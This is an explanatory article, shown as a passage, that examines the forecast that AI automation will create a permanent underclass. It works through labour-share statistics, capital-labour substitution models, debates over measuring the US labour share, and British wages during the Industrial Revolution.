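# Does automation lead to a permanent elite and a permanently excluded population? The evidence from labour's share, wealth data and economic models

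## The claim and the ideas it rests on

"Permanent underclass" is the common name for a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually let machines do nearly all work. The owners of capital, meaning assets such as machines, buildings, software, land and firms, will then receive nearly all income. Their heirs will keep it, and everyone else will have no way to regain a share. The idea circulates mainly among people who build AI systems or invest in them. A few economists defend a more careful version, and many others reject it.

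### Where the idea comes from

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s with his book *Challenge to Affluence*. According to an October 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, Myrdal argued that automation was pushing unskilled people out of a shrinking market for basic labour and leaving them permanently outside it, "not only unemployed but unemployable". The reviewer thought he had asserted this more than demonstrated it. By 1989 the word's meaning had changed, according to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (May 2026). Writers then used it for people who lived on welfare although they could work, and whose neighbourhoods suffered from crime, drug abuse and illiteracy.

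The phrase "permanent underclass" has only recently been linked to AI. *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a history of the phrase by the social media analysis company Pulsar, found it in scattered forum threads as shorthand for inequality in general. Technologists took it up during 2025, and Kyle Chayka then described their use of it in The New Yorker. Chayka traced much of the theory behind it to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who seems never to have used the phrase in public.

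The best-known account of the belief is the journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026). People who hold it think there is a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. After that, they expect everyone to stay in the class they are already in. The rich will put superintelligent machines to work, and the rest, whom nobody will have reason to employ, will live on "welfare scraps". Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, said more bluntly that within a few years the value of labour collapses and capital "accretes to owners on a runaway loop" (quoted in Saxifrage's *Escape the Permanent Underclass*).

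Sun reports this view without endorsing it, and notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect the scenario. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun called the phrase partly a meme and a hyperbole. Sun also said that the vast majority of people Sun knew in the AI industry expected AI, by default, to increase inequality and reduce mobility, and that workers in their twenties said they had chosen their jobs to escape the underclass. These accounts are good evidence of the industry's fears, but they are a weak basis for a forecast because most of these people are not economists and many have money at stake.

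The scholarly version of the claim starts from different premises. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the longest run. The prediction assumes that governments do not tax capital heavily and progressively across the whole world, and that the rich do not become unusually generous. Trammell and Patel do not say when this would happen.

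Others dispute the forecast or treat it as one possibility among several. City Journal argues that no permanent underclass is coming, because human wants are unlimited and displaced workers can always turn to something else. It also warns that an AI-funded welfare state could create such an underclass. In a speech titled *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) describes a scenario in which very rapid AI adoption leaves a large share of the population "essentially unemployable", though his base case is a painful but fairly short disruption.

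### Four claims in one

The forecast joins four claims that people often accept or reject together:

- labour's share of income falls towards zero;
- ownership of capital stays concentrated;
- the same families keep that capital;
- everyone else has no way back to a share in the gains.

Each can be true while the next is false, and small invented cases are enough to show it.

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of assets. *What remains scarce after AGI* (Imas and Trammell, 2026) puts the historical labour share at about 60%, with most of the rest going to the owners of machines, land and companies. In a country of a hundred people where robots made everything and each person owned one hundredth of the robots, the labour share would be zero, but all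 incomes would be equal. Governments could deliberately move towards such an arrangement. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes proposals for "universal basic capital", under which the state gives citizens shares in companies and may restrict their right to sell them.

The effect of a falling labour share depends on who owns the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every American held the same mix of assets, in today's unequal amounts, and the capital share rose to 100%, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75, because income would be proportional to wealth. Concentrated ownership of something that earns little adds very little to income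 inequality. This is the case with America's carrots, 60–80% of which are produced by two private firms, according to the same essay.

Wealth concentration is the share of wealth that the top group holds at one moment, whoever its members are. Wealth persistence is the degree to which the same people or families keep their place in the ranking over time. Concentration can stay high without persistence. Suppose one of four families has 70 units of wealth and the other three have 10 each, and the large fortune passes to a different family each generation, so that each family holds it once in four generations. The Gini coefficient is 0.45 in every generation, but the families' average holdings over the four generations are identical. The coefficient would also be 0.45 in every generation if a single family held the 70 units throughout, so a series of Gini coefficients can't distinguish the two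 cases.

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, an essay on wealth after human-level AI, Paul Christiano focuses on how long the effects of a wealth distribution last. He writes that the distribution a thousand years ago appears to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on today's world, but that the distribution soon after human-level AI arrives may matter for a very long time. This claim predicts a break with the past, so historical evidence of high wealth concentration cannot establish it.

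A hereditary elite can exist without everyone else being excluded. Exclusion means having no way to share in the economy's gains, whether through work, ownership, transfers or politics. Suppose ten families own every robot and pass them all to their children for two hundred years, while a tax gives half of each year's output to the rest of the population. When output doubles, so do the payments. The elite is permanent and nobody else can join it, but nobody is excluded in this sense. If the payment instead stayed fixed and covered only food and shelter while the economy grew a hundredfold, the country would come close to the "welfare scraps" of Sun's account. Trammell and Ho observe that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Whether voters could still secure such transfers after their work had lost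 its value is a political question that can't be answered by measuring the capital share.

Exclusion can also happen when none of the other three claims holds. In the America that Myrdal described, most people kept their jobs and a minority could not get back into work. Even if workers received 60% of an economy's income, capital were widely owned and fortunes changed hands every generation, a twentieth of the workforce could still be unable to find any employer willing to hire them.

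People who debate the forecast sometimes separate these claims. The AI engineer and writer swyx agrees that an underclass will exist and gaps will widen, but objects to the word "permanent", arguing that AI also makes it easier to move between classes.

### Falling shares, falling wages and rent

Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. If an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, and later produces 1,000 and pays the same number of workers 200, their pay has more than tripled but their share has dropped from 60% to 20%. This leaves them much poorer relative to the owners of capital.

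In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Brian Albrecht describes two ways labour's share of income could vanish. Labour could become worthless however much capital there is, in which case wages would vanish too. Or workers could still earn an hourly wage, but capital income could grow so large that wages become a negligible share of the total. Sun's interviewees mostly fear the first, but Trammell and Patel's argument requires only the second, and they say wages could be very high in the world they describe.

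The difference also affects what "full automation" means. Here it means that machines can do every task people are now paid to do, even if using them for some of those tasks would not be profitable. Trammell and Patel also require capital to be abundant, but they are less strict about tasks, counting a job as automated if customers regard some machine-made alternative as a fairly close substitute. Under their definition, human musicians can still give concerts, as long as audiences do not rapidly shift their spending towards those concerts as machine-made music becomes plentiful.

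The capital share combines two kinds of income. One is the return on things competitors can copy, such as the machines in a factory. The other is rent, which economists define as income from owning something whose supply cannot easily grow, such as land, a patent or a dominant market position. As robots multiply, competition among their owners tends to push down the return on each robot. The owner of the world's most beautiful beach faces no such competition and can charge more as everyone else gets richer. The capital share could therefore rise because machines are abundant or because something else is scarce, and the two causes call for different remedies.

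### How easily capital replaces labour

Whether more capital raises capital's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital.

As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. This is because a 1% increase in capital per worker reduces the earnings of each unit of capital, relative to the wage, by 1% divided by the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, these relative earnings fall by 2%, which outweighs the extra capital, so capital's share shrinks. At an elasticity of 2, they fall by only 0.5%, so the share grows.

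Economists usually work this out with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". It is a formula for output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = [0.35 × K^ρ + 0.65 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and 0.35 and 0.65 are the weights on capital and labour. At σ = 1 the formula simplifies to Y = K^0.35 × L^0.65. Capital and labour both start at 1, so output is also 1. If each earns what one more unit of it would add to output, capital receives 0.35 and labour 0.65.

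If capital increases tenfold while labour and technology stay fixed, the labour term remains 0.65. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the capital term shrinks to 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 and capital's share is 0.035 / 0.685, or about 5%. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the capital term grows to 0.35 × 3.16 = 1.11 and capital's share is 1.11 / 1.76, or about 63%.

| Case | Output | Capital share | Total capital income | Wage |
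|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1.00 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 1.46 | 5% | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 1 | 2.24 | 35% | 0.78 | 1.46 |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 2 | 3.09 | 63% | 1.94 | 1.14 |

The wage rises in all three cases, including the one in which labour's share drops from 65% to 37%. In the last case, with 10,000 times the original capital, labour's share is below 2% but the wage is about 36 times its starting level.

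At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners of capital earn less in total even though they own ten times as much. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with oases. A few people who own all the water in a desert can charge a great deal for it. If they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls by even more, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it. Similarly, hammers are worth little without people to swing them.

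This is their main disagreement with the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) argued that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation. His argument holds only if the elasticity is above one. Trammell and Patel reply that the evidence suggests it is below one, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least for the United States, capital does not substitute easily for labour. They expect AI to push the elasticity above one, a forecast that past estimates can neither confirm nor rule out.

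An elasticity above one is also not sufficient. Albrecht argues that accumulation can reduce labour's share to zero only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting, however much capital there is. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a unit of capital earns 0.35 at first and 0.19 after the tenfold increase, and the return approaches about 0.12 as capital continues to grow. If depreciation plus the reward for waiting is higher than that, people eventually stop adding capital and the capital share stops rising. A shortage of land could reduce the return further.

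The example leaves out what worries workers most, which is that automation can move tasks from people to machines. More capital of the existing kind always raises the wage in this formula, because each worker has more to work with. Moving tasks to machines changes the formula itself by raising capital's weight. If that weight rises from 0.35 to 0.9 and the amount of capital stays the same, the wage falls from 0.65 to 0.10.

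## Labour's share of national income: what the figures show

Labour's share of income in the United States has been falling since about 2000, and in 2026 the two main official measures were at their lowest levels in many decades. Workers still receive about half of all income. The size of the measured fall depends on how statisticians treat self-employed people, business owners, worn-out equipment, software and housing. Economists disagree about what caused the fall.

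### The two American measures

The better-known measure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of 5 November, workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The peak was 66.2%, in the last quarter of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

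Many articles instead quote 52.8%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published for the second quarter on 3 September. That figure is out of date because the government revised its national accounts at the end of September. *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives the revised series as an index. The index is 93.729 for the third quarter, when the share was 53.0%, and 94.362 for the second, which implies a share of about 53.4%. For the first quarter, Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a share of 54.1% in May, the BLS lowered it to 53.7% in June, and the index now implies 54.0%. Revisions of this size are as large as the share's change in a typical year. The BLS is due to revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

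The second measure, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), is employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits were at a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The underlying accounts, in the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), show that profits rose by $206 billion that quarter and $384 billion the quarter before. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

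| | BLS labour share | BEA employee pay |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| Part of the economy | Businesses outside farming, about 76% of GDP | The whole economy |
| Work of the self-employed | Credits them with employees' average hourly pay | Excludes it from pay |
| Government and non-profit bodies | Excludes them | Includes them |
| Homes that their owners live in | Excludes them | Includes their rental value in total income |

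Neither percentage is quite what people mean by labour's share of national income, although news reports use that phrase for both.

Annual figures from FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* put employee pay at 49.5% in 1929, 58.4% in 1970, 56.6% in 2000 and 51.9% in 2024. The September revision of the series lowered the 2024 figure to 51.4% and put 2025 at 50.9%. The 1929 and 2026 shares are similar partly because of how the measure defines pay. In 1929 many more Americans were self-employed farmers and shopkeepers, and the measure counts none of their earnings as pay. Part of the rise up to 1970 came from people leaving such work for jobs with an employer.

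The fall has not been steady. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The BLS index was almost the same in mid-2015 and at the end of 2019, equivalent to a share of about 56.3% on both dates. The share has fallen another 3.3 percentage points since the end of 2019.

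### Other countries

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, 2014) used company data from 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012. Labour's share trended downwards in 42 of them, and the global share fell by about five percentage points. *World Employment and Social Outlook* (International Labour Organization, 2024) found that the global share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, with nearly 40% of that fall occurring in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022.

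Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) dispute the comparison in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*. American statisticians exclude most housing and all self-employed people from the corporate sector, while statisticians in many other countries include a good deal of both. Gutiérrez and Piton adjusted the national accounts to a common definition and found that labour's share had been fairly stable in the major advanced economies other than the United States. This counts against any explanation that relies on technology alone, because European and Japanese firms could buy the same computers and robots.

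### How much of the fall is a matter of measurement

The income of self-employed people mixes pay and profit. If a plumber earns $60,000 in a year, part of it comes from working and part from owning a van and tools, and no record separates the two. The BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If those employees average $40 an hour and the plumber works 2,000 hours, the BLS records $80,000 of labour income, which is more than the plumber made. The size of such errors varies over time with the number of self-employed people and their earnings. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, traced about a third of the fall in the published series to this method, which leaves about two-thirds that the method doesn't explain.

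The BEA figure avoids this guess by counting only employees, and it has also fallen. But it leaves out what contractors are paid for their work. Rebecca Crosby's September 2026 article for Popular Information describes a proposed federal rule that would let employers treat more workers as independent contractors. If a company reclassified its drivers under such a rule and paid them the same as before, their earnings would no longer count as employee compensation, though the BLS would still count their hours as labour.

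Incorporated businesses raise a related problem, because their owners can report pay for their own work as profit. Many American firms pay no corporate income tax, and their profits pass directly to the owners' personal tax returns. An owner who works full time in such a firm can often save payroll tax by taking a small salary and a large profit. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and colleagues used tax records to show that these firms' profits fell by about three-quarters after an owner retired or died early. Most of what the owners had reported as profit therefore seems to have been a reward for their own work and skill. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), the same economists estimated that the growth of such firms accounts for about a third of the fall in labour's share of corporate income since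 1978. As with the earlier correction, about two-thirds of the fall remains. The two corrections apply to different groups and periods, so they cannot simply be added together.

Depreciation is the value that equipment and buildings lose each year through wear and ageing. Both American measures include it in total income, although owners must spend that money on replacements to keep their capital intact. In accounts that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in January, employee pay was 62.1% of national income after depreciation in 2024, compared with 51.9% of gross domestic income in the BEA data of the time. Removing depreciation thus raises labour's share by about ten points. It also affects the trend, because firms now spend more of their money on computers and software, which lose value faster than factories do. Benjamin Bridgman (2018), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, found that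 the American fall was smaller after he removed depreciation and taxes on production. In the Federal Reserve's figures, which predate the latest revision, pay stayed between 61% and 63% of national income from 2022 to the third quarter of 2025.

Intangible assets, such as software, research and film rights, make the largest difference. Statisticians used to treat a firm's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. From 1999 they counted it as investment, and in 2013 they extended this to research and artistic works. Suppose an economy has a recorded income of 100, with 60 going to workers, including 10 for engineers who write software for their own employers. Under the newer rule, the software counts as a product worth 10, so recorded income rises to 110. Statisticians assign the extra 10 to the owners of capital. Workers still receive 60, but their share drops from 60% to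 about 55%. As firms invest more in intangibles, workers' recorded share keeps falling.

Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, recalculated the American share since 1929 under the old accounting treatment and found no downward trend. The fall could still be real, because a firm that owns valuable software does earn income from it, which the older accounts missed. But the recalculation shows that the trend depends on assigning all the income from intangibles to owners, when some of it may reach engineers and managers through bonuses and company shares.

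Housing matters because national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and count the rent they would have paid as capital income. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Matthew Rognlie (2015) separated housing from the rest of the economy in the large rich countries. Capital's share after depreciation fell from the late 1940s to the 1970s and then rose, ending somewhat higher than it began. Housing accounted for all of that long-run increase, while in all other industries combined the fall and later rise roughly cancelled out.

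Rognlie's finding weakens the idea that capital has been steadily displacing labour since the war, because rents on houses have little to do with machines. But it can't explain the fall in the BLS series, which excludes owner-occupied homes. His data also end around 2010, before the latest decline.

### Rival explanations

Of the explanations for labour's falling share, automation is the most closely related to the forecast of a permanent underclass. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) estimated how much demand for American labour fell as machines took over tasks and how much it rose as new tasks were created for people. Between 1947 and 1987 the losses and gains almost balanced, at 0.48% and 0.47% a year. Between 1987 and 2017 the losses rose to 0.70% a year and the gains shrank to 0.35%. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the losses mainly from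 falling labour shares within industries and did not observe the tasks directly, so some of what they attribute to automation could have had other causes.

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that cheaper capital goods explain about half of the global decline in labour's share. Computers and other equipment have become much less expensive relative to consumer goods, and firms have bought more of them. They found that labour's share fell most in countries where the relative price of capital goods had fallen most. Cheaper capital goods reduce labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, and they put it at about 1.25.

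Labour's share can also fall without any firm replacing its workers. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2020) uses American census records of businesses from 1982 onwards. Labour's share in the typical firm hardly changed. Most of the decline came from sales moving to very large, productive firms that spend an unusually small part of their revenue on wages. Labour's share fell more in industries where a few firms had gained a larger part of the market. These firms may have grown because they were better at automating, so the finding does not rule out technology as a cause.

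Other economists blame the fall in labour's share on rising markups, the amount by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup of American listed companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. James Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, found a much smaller rise after including the costs of marketing and management, which have grown as a share of companies' spending. Simcha Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimated what companies would have to pay investors for the capital they use, at normal rates of return. He found that this cost had fallen as a share of income along with wages, while profit beyond the normal return had grown. Such profit suggests market power more than an abundance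 of machines, although capital missing from the accounts could also produce it.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that workers have lost the ability to claim part of their employers' profits. They added up the extra pay workers get for belonging to a union or for working in a large firm or a high-paying industry. This fell from about 12% of the income of non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, which is enough to account for the decline in labour's share. Phillips likewise writes that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the labour shortages of the pandemic.

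The last possible explanation is trade. Elsby and colleagues found that labour's share fell most in the American industries facing the greatest increase in imports. They estimated that imports could explain 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which payroll's share of income fell over a quarter of a century. But Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labour's share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where it should have risen if rich countries had simply moved labour-intensive work there.

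Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield (2022) observe in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* that published estimates of how much each cause contributed add up to several times the actual fall. One reason is that many researchers compare industries or regions and then apply the result to the whole country, which can count the same decline more than once. No one has convincingly divided the fall among its causes. The causes matter for the forecast because a decline due to weak unions or monopoly pricing gives no reason to expect labour's share to keep falling towards zero as machines improve.

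### Whether AI caused the 2026 fall

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the recent fall in labour's share largely predate the AI boom. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, employers' caution after hiring too many people during the pandemic recovery, and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in fewer firms. Daco does not find the history reassuring, and says labour's share could fall below 50% if gains remain concentrated.

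Labour's share equals hourly pay divided by the price of output times output per hour, so it falls when pay grows more slowly than prices and productivity combined. According to the BLS, hourly pay rose by 4.5% and productivity by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour's share fell by 1.6%. This implies that output prices rose by about 4%. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should have grown unusually fast, but its growth was slightly below the average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Hourly pay rose by 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, so workers' purchasing power increased even as their share declined.

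The drop to 52.8% in the second quarter had even less to do with productivity. In the September figures, the labour cost of each unit of business output rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while the price of that output rose at 7.4%. Over one quarter, that gap would lower labour's share from 53.7% to 52.9%, almost exactly the fall the BLS published. Roytburg mentions oil-driven inflation that spring and summer. When prices jump before wages adjust, labour's share can fall temporarily without any change in technology.

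The timing of the long decline supports Daco, though the latest part of it does so less clearly. Employee pay fell by 7.0 percentage points as a share of gross domestic income between 2000 and the third quarter of 2026. Of that fall, 4.9 points had happened by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only near the end of that year. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan whom Phillips quotes, also finds that the return on capital shifted to a higher level around the pandemic. But pay's share has fallen by 1.8 points since 2024, while companies adopted AI rapidly. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the low share at least partly to that adoption, and Phillips reports that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay. National totals cannot show whether AI contributed to the recent fall, because they do not separate firms that use AI from firms that do not.

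### What estimates of the elasticity imply about the past

Piketty's argument requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. He inferred a value between 1.3 and 1.6 from the long-run history of capital and its returns, but most direct estimates are lower.

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used records of individual American factories to estimate how easily capital substitutes for labour. They first compared factories in high-wage and low-wage places to see how much more machinery plants use when labour is expensive. They then added the effect of customers switching between plants, since higher wages raise prices more at factories that use many workers. For manufacturing as a whole, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 0.7. At that level, an increase in capital raises labour's share, so capital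 accumulation cannot have caused the fall in labour's share of manufacturing income. Either technology changed in a way that favours capital, or something other than technology was responsible.

Michael Knoblach, Martin Roessler and Patrick Zwerschke (2020), whose review of 2,419 estimates Trammell and Patel cite, put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Sebastian Gechert, Tomas Havranek, Zuzana Irsova and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They argue that this average is too high because researchers tend not to publish very low or negative results. After correcting for this and for weaker methods, they arrived at about 0.3.

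Piketty's argument has a further difficulty, which Rognlie pointed out. Piketty measures income after depreciation, while most estimates of the elasticity use income before it. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and loses 5% to depreciation, leaving 5%. If more capital pushes the gross return down to 9%, the gross return has fallen by a tenth but the net return has fallen by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. Owners' net income is therefore more sensitive to accumulation, and the elasticity that matters for it is lower:

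net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net capital share / gross capital share)

If capital receives 40 of every 100 units of income and 16 of those 40 cover depreciation, its net share is 24 out of 84, or about 29%. Accumulating capital would then raise its net share only if the gross elasticity of substitution exceeded 1.4. Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25, one of the higher estimates, is below that threshold and gives a net elasticity of only 0.9.

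This is strong evidence against Piketty's mechanism as an explanation of the past. It is a weaker guide to the future, because the elasticity of 0.6 comes from factories that need operators and could be different in fully automated ones.

### Extending the trend

Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares labour's share of 52.8% in mid-2026 with 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. The share fell 11.1 percentage points in a little over 26 years, or 0.42 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 5% in about 113 years. However, the two figures come from different versions of the data, as the 63.9% is from a 2017 BLS article and the 52.8% is from the September 2026 release, which the BLS has since replaced.

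Putting the current 53.0% in place of 52.8% changes the answer only to about 117 years. Revisions to the older number could matter more. If the true figure for 2000 were two points higher or lower, the date would be roughly 99 or 143 years away. Comparisons that avoid the problem give a wider range:

| Measure and period | Fall per year | Time until the share reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| BEA employee pay, 2000 to 2024 | 0.20 points | about 240 years |
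| BLS share, end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.49 points | about 98 years |
| BLS share, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.86 points | about 56 years |

The figures in the BEA row come from a single version of the data. The September 2026 revisions changed figures only from 2021 onward, so the 2019 figure in the second row is still comparable with the newest one. The last row also uses a single version, but it covers only one year, which is a poor guide to a trend, particularly when inflation surged that year.

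Of the simple assumptions, a straight line is also the most favourable to the forecast. If the share instead kept shrinking by a constant percentage each year, about 0.7% as in Crosby's comparison, it would take more than 300 years to reach 5%. There is no economic reason why the decline must follow either pattern, and several of its proposed causes would stop lowering the share well before it reached zero.

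A collapse of labour's share within the lifetime of people now working would therefore need a sharp break from the trend of the past quarter-century, such as the one Trammell and Patel expect. The labour-share data cannot show whether that break will come, because they cover only years in which capital still needed people to work with it.

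## How earlier waves of mechanisation ended for workers and owners

Machines have replaced large numbers of workers several times since the late eighteenth century, and average wages later rose far above their old level. The recovery sometimes took decades, and many who lost their work did not share in it. Horses had no such recovery, and economists have used them as a warning about human labour since the 1960s.

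### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described factory owners growing rich while workers gained nothing. His yearly growth rates show when wages stalled:

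| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.3% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.4% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.9% | 1.61% |

Average pay did not begin to grow until about 1830, when someone who had started work at fifteen in 1800 was forty-five. Estimated growth rates imply that by 1900 output per worker was about 2.5 times its 1800 level and the real wage about 2.4 times, so wages took a century to nearly catch up with output.

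In Britain, capital owners' profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, and stayed near that level until the First World War. Labour's share fell from about 60% to about half, then returned to its old level by around 1900. Landowners' share fell throughout, from 22% in 1770 to 10% in 1860 by Allen's estimate. Land had supported the old elite, and it became much less important as capital's share rose.

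Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. Steam engines and spinning machines raised what each worker could produce, but only if someone built the mills, houses and docks that went with them. In his model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2 in 1810, so production required them in nearly fixed proportions. New technology therefore increased the demand for capital faster than owners could supply it. The yearly return on capital rose from near 10% to more than 20%, and profits rose as a share of income.

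Those profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landlords about a seventh. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

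Allen tested this by changing the model's inputs. Without population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country had fewer new workers to house and equip. Without the faster technical progress, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not increase. But the population grew just as quickly after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause.

Allen argues that capital's share rose in Britain during Engels' pause because capital was scarce and could not easily replace labour, so building more of it eventually helped workers. If he is right, this was almost the opposite of what Trammell and Patel predict, because their forecast depends on capital replacing labour easily.

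The United States has also had decades of rapid technical progress, stagnant typical wages and soaring profits in recent times, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019). This resemblance is reassuring only if the cause is the same.

### The dispute over the British figures

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, argued in works from 2001 to 2007 that workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. He used a new index of consumer prices to calculate wage growth, which he found was faster than earlier estimates, and he also found slower growth in national income. Allen replies that an index combining the best parts of Clark's work and Charles Feinstein's older series is much closer to Feinstein's. Clark's wage series also contains a pause, though a milder one, and Allen's model fits it almost as well.

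Clark and Allen disagree about national income growth because they differ on how high income was in 1801. Clark found higher rents for that year than the tax records imply, which raises his estimate of income and makes later growth look slower. Allen objects that Clark's rents come from newly signed leases. New tenants paid more than the average tenant during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, so these leases overstate what landlords as a whole received.

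Later research raises a more serious problem for Allen's explanation. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2022) used newer data to confirm that output per worker grew faster than workers' purchasing power, but found that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers buy become more expensive relative to the goods they make. A weaver's pay could then keep up with the value of the cloth without buying any more bread.

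Allen worked out his low elasticity from the shift in income shares between 1770 and 1860. If that shift was small, there is less reason to think a shortage of capital held wages down, and more reason to blame expensive food. Allen's model reproduces the pause without bad harvests, the wars or the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, so he regards them as incidental. They may still have contributed, because a model can fit the data without including every cause.

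Hours of work are uncertain too. Historians usually estimate yearly incomes by multiplying a daily wage by an assumed number of working days. In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) studied men on yearly contracts and concluded that this method understates incomes in the industrial period, because people worked more days than historians had assumed. To that extent workers did earn more, but they gave up free time to do so.

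These averages do not show what happened to the workers whom machines directly replaced. George Henry Wood's 1910 estimates put the number of handloom weavers in Britain's cotton trade at about 240,000 in 1820, 43,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1860. Their weekly earnings fell by roughly two-thirds between 1806 and 1830, before most of them left the trade. The later rise in average wages came in other occupations.

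### The move out of farming

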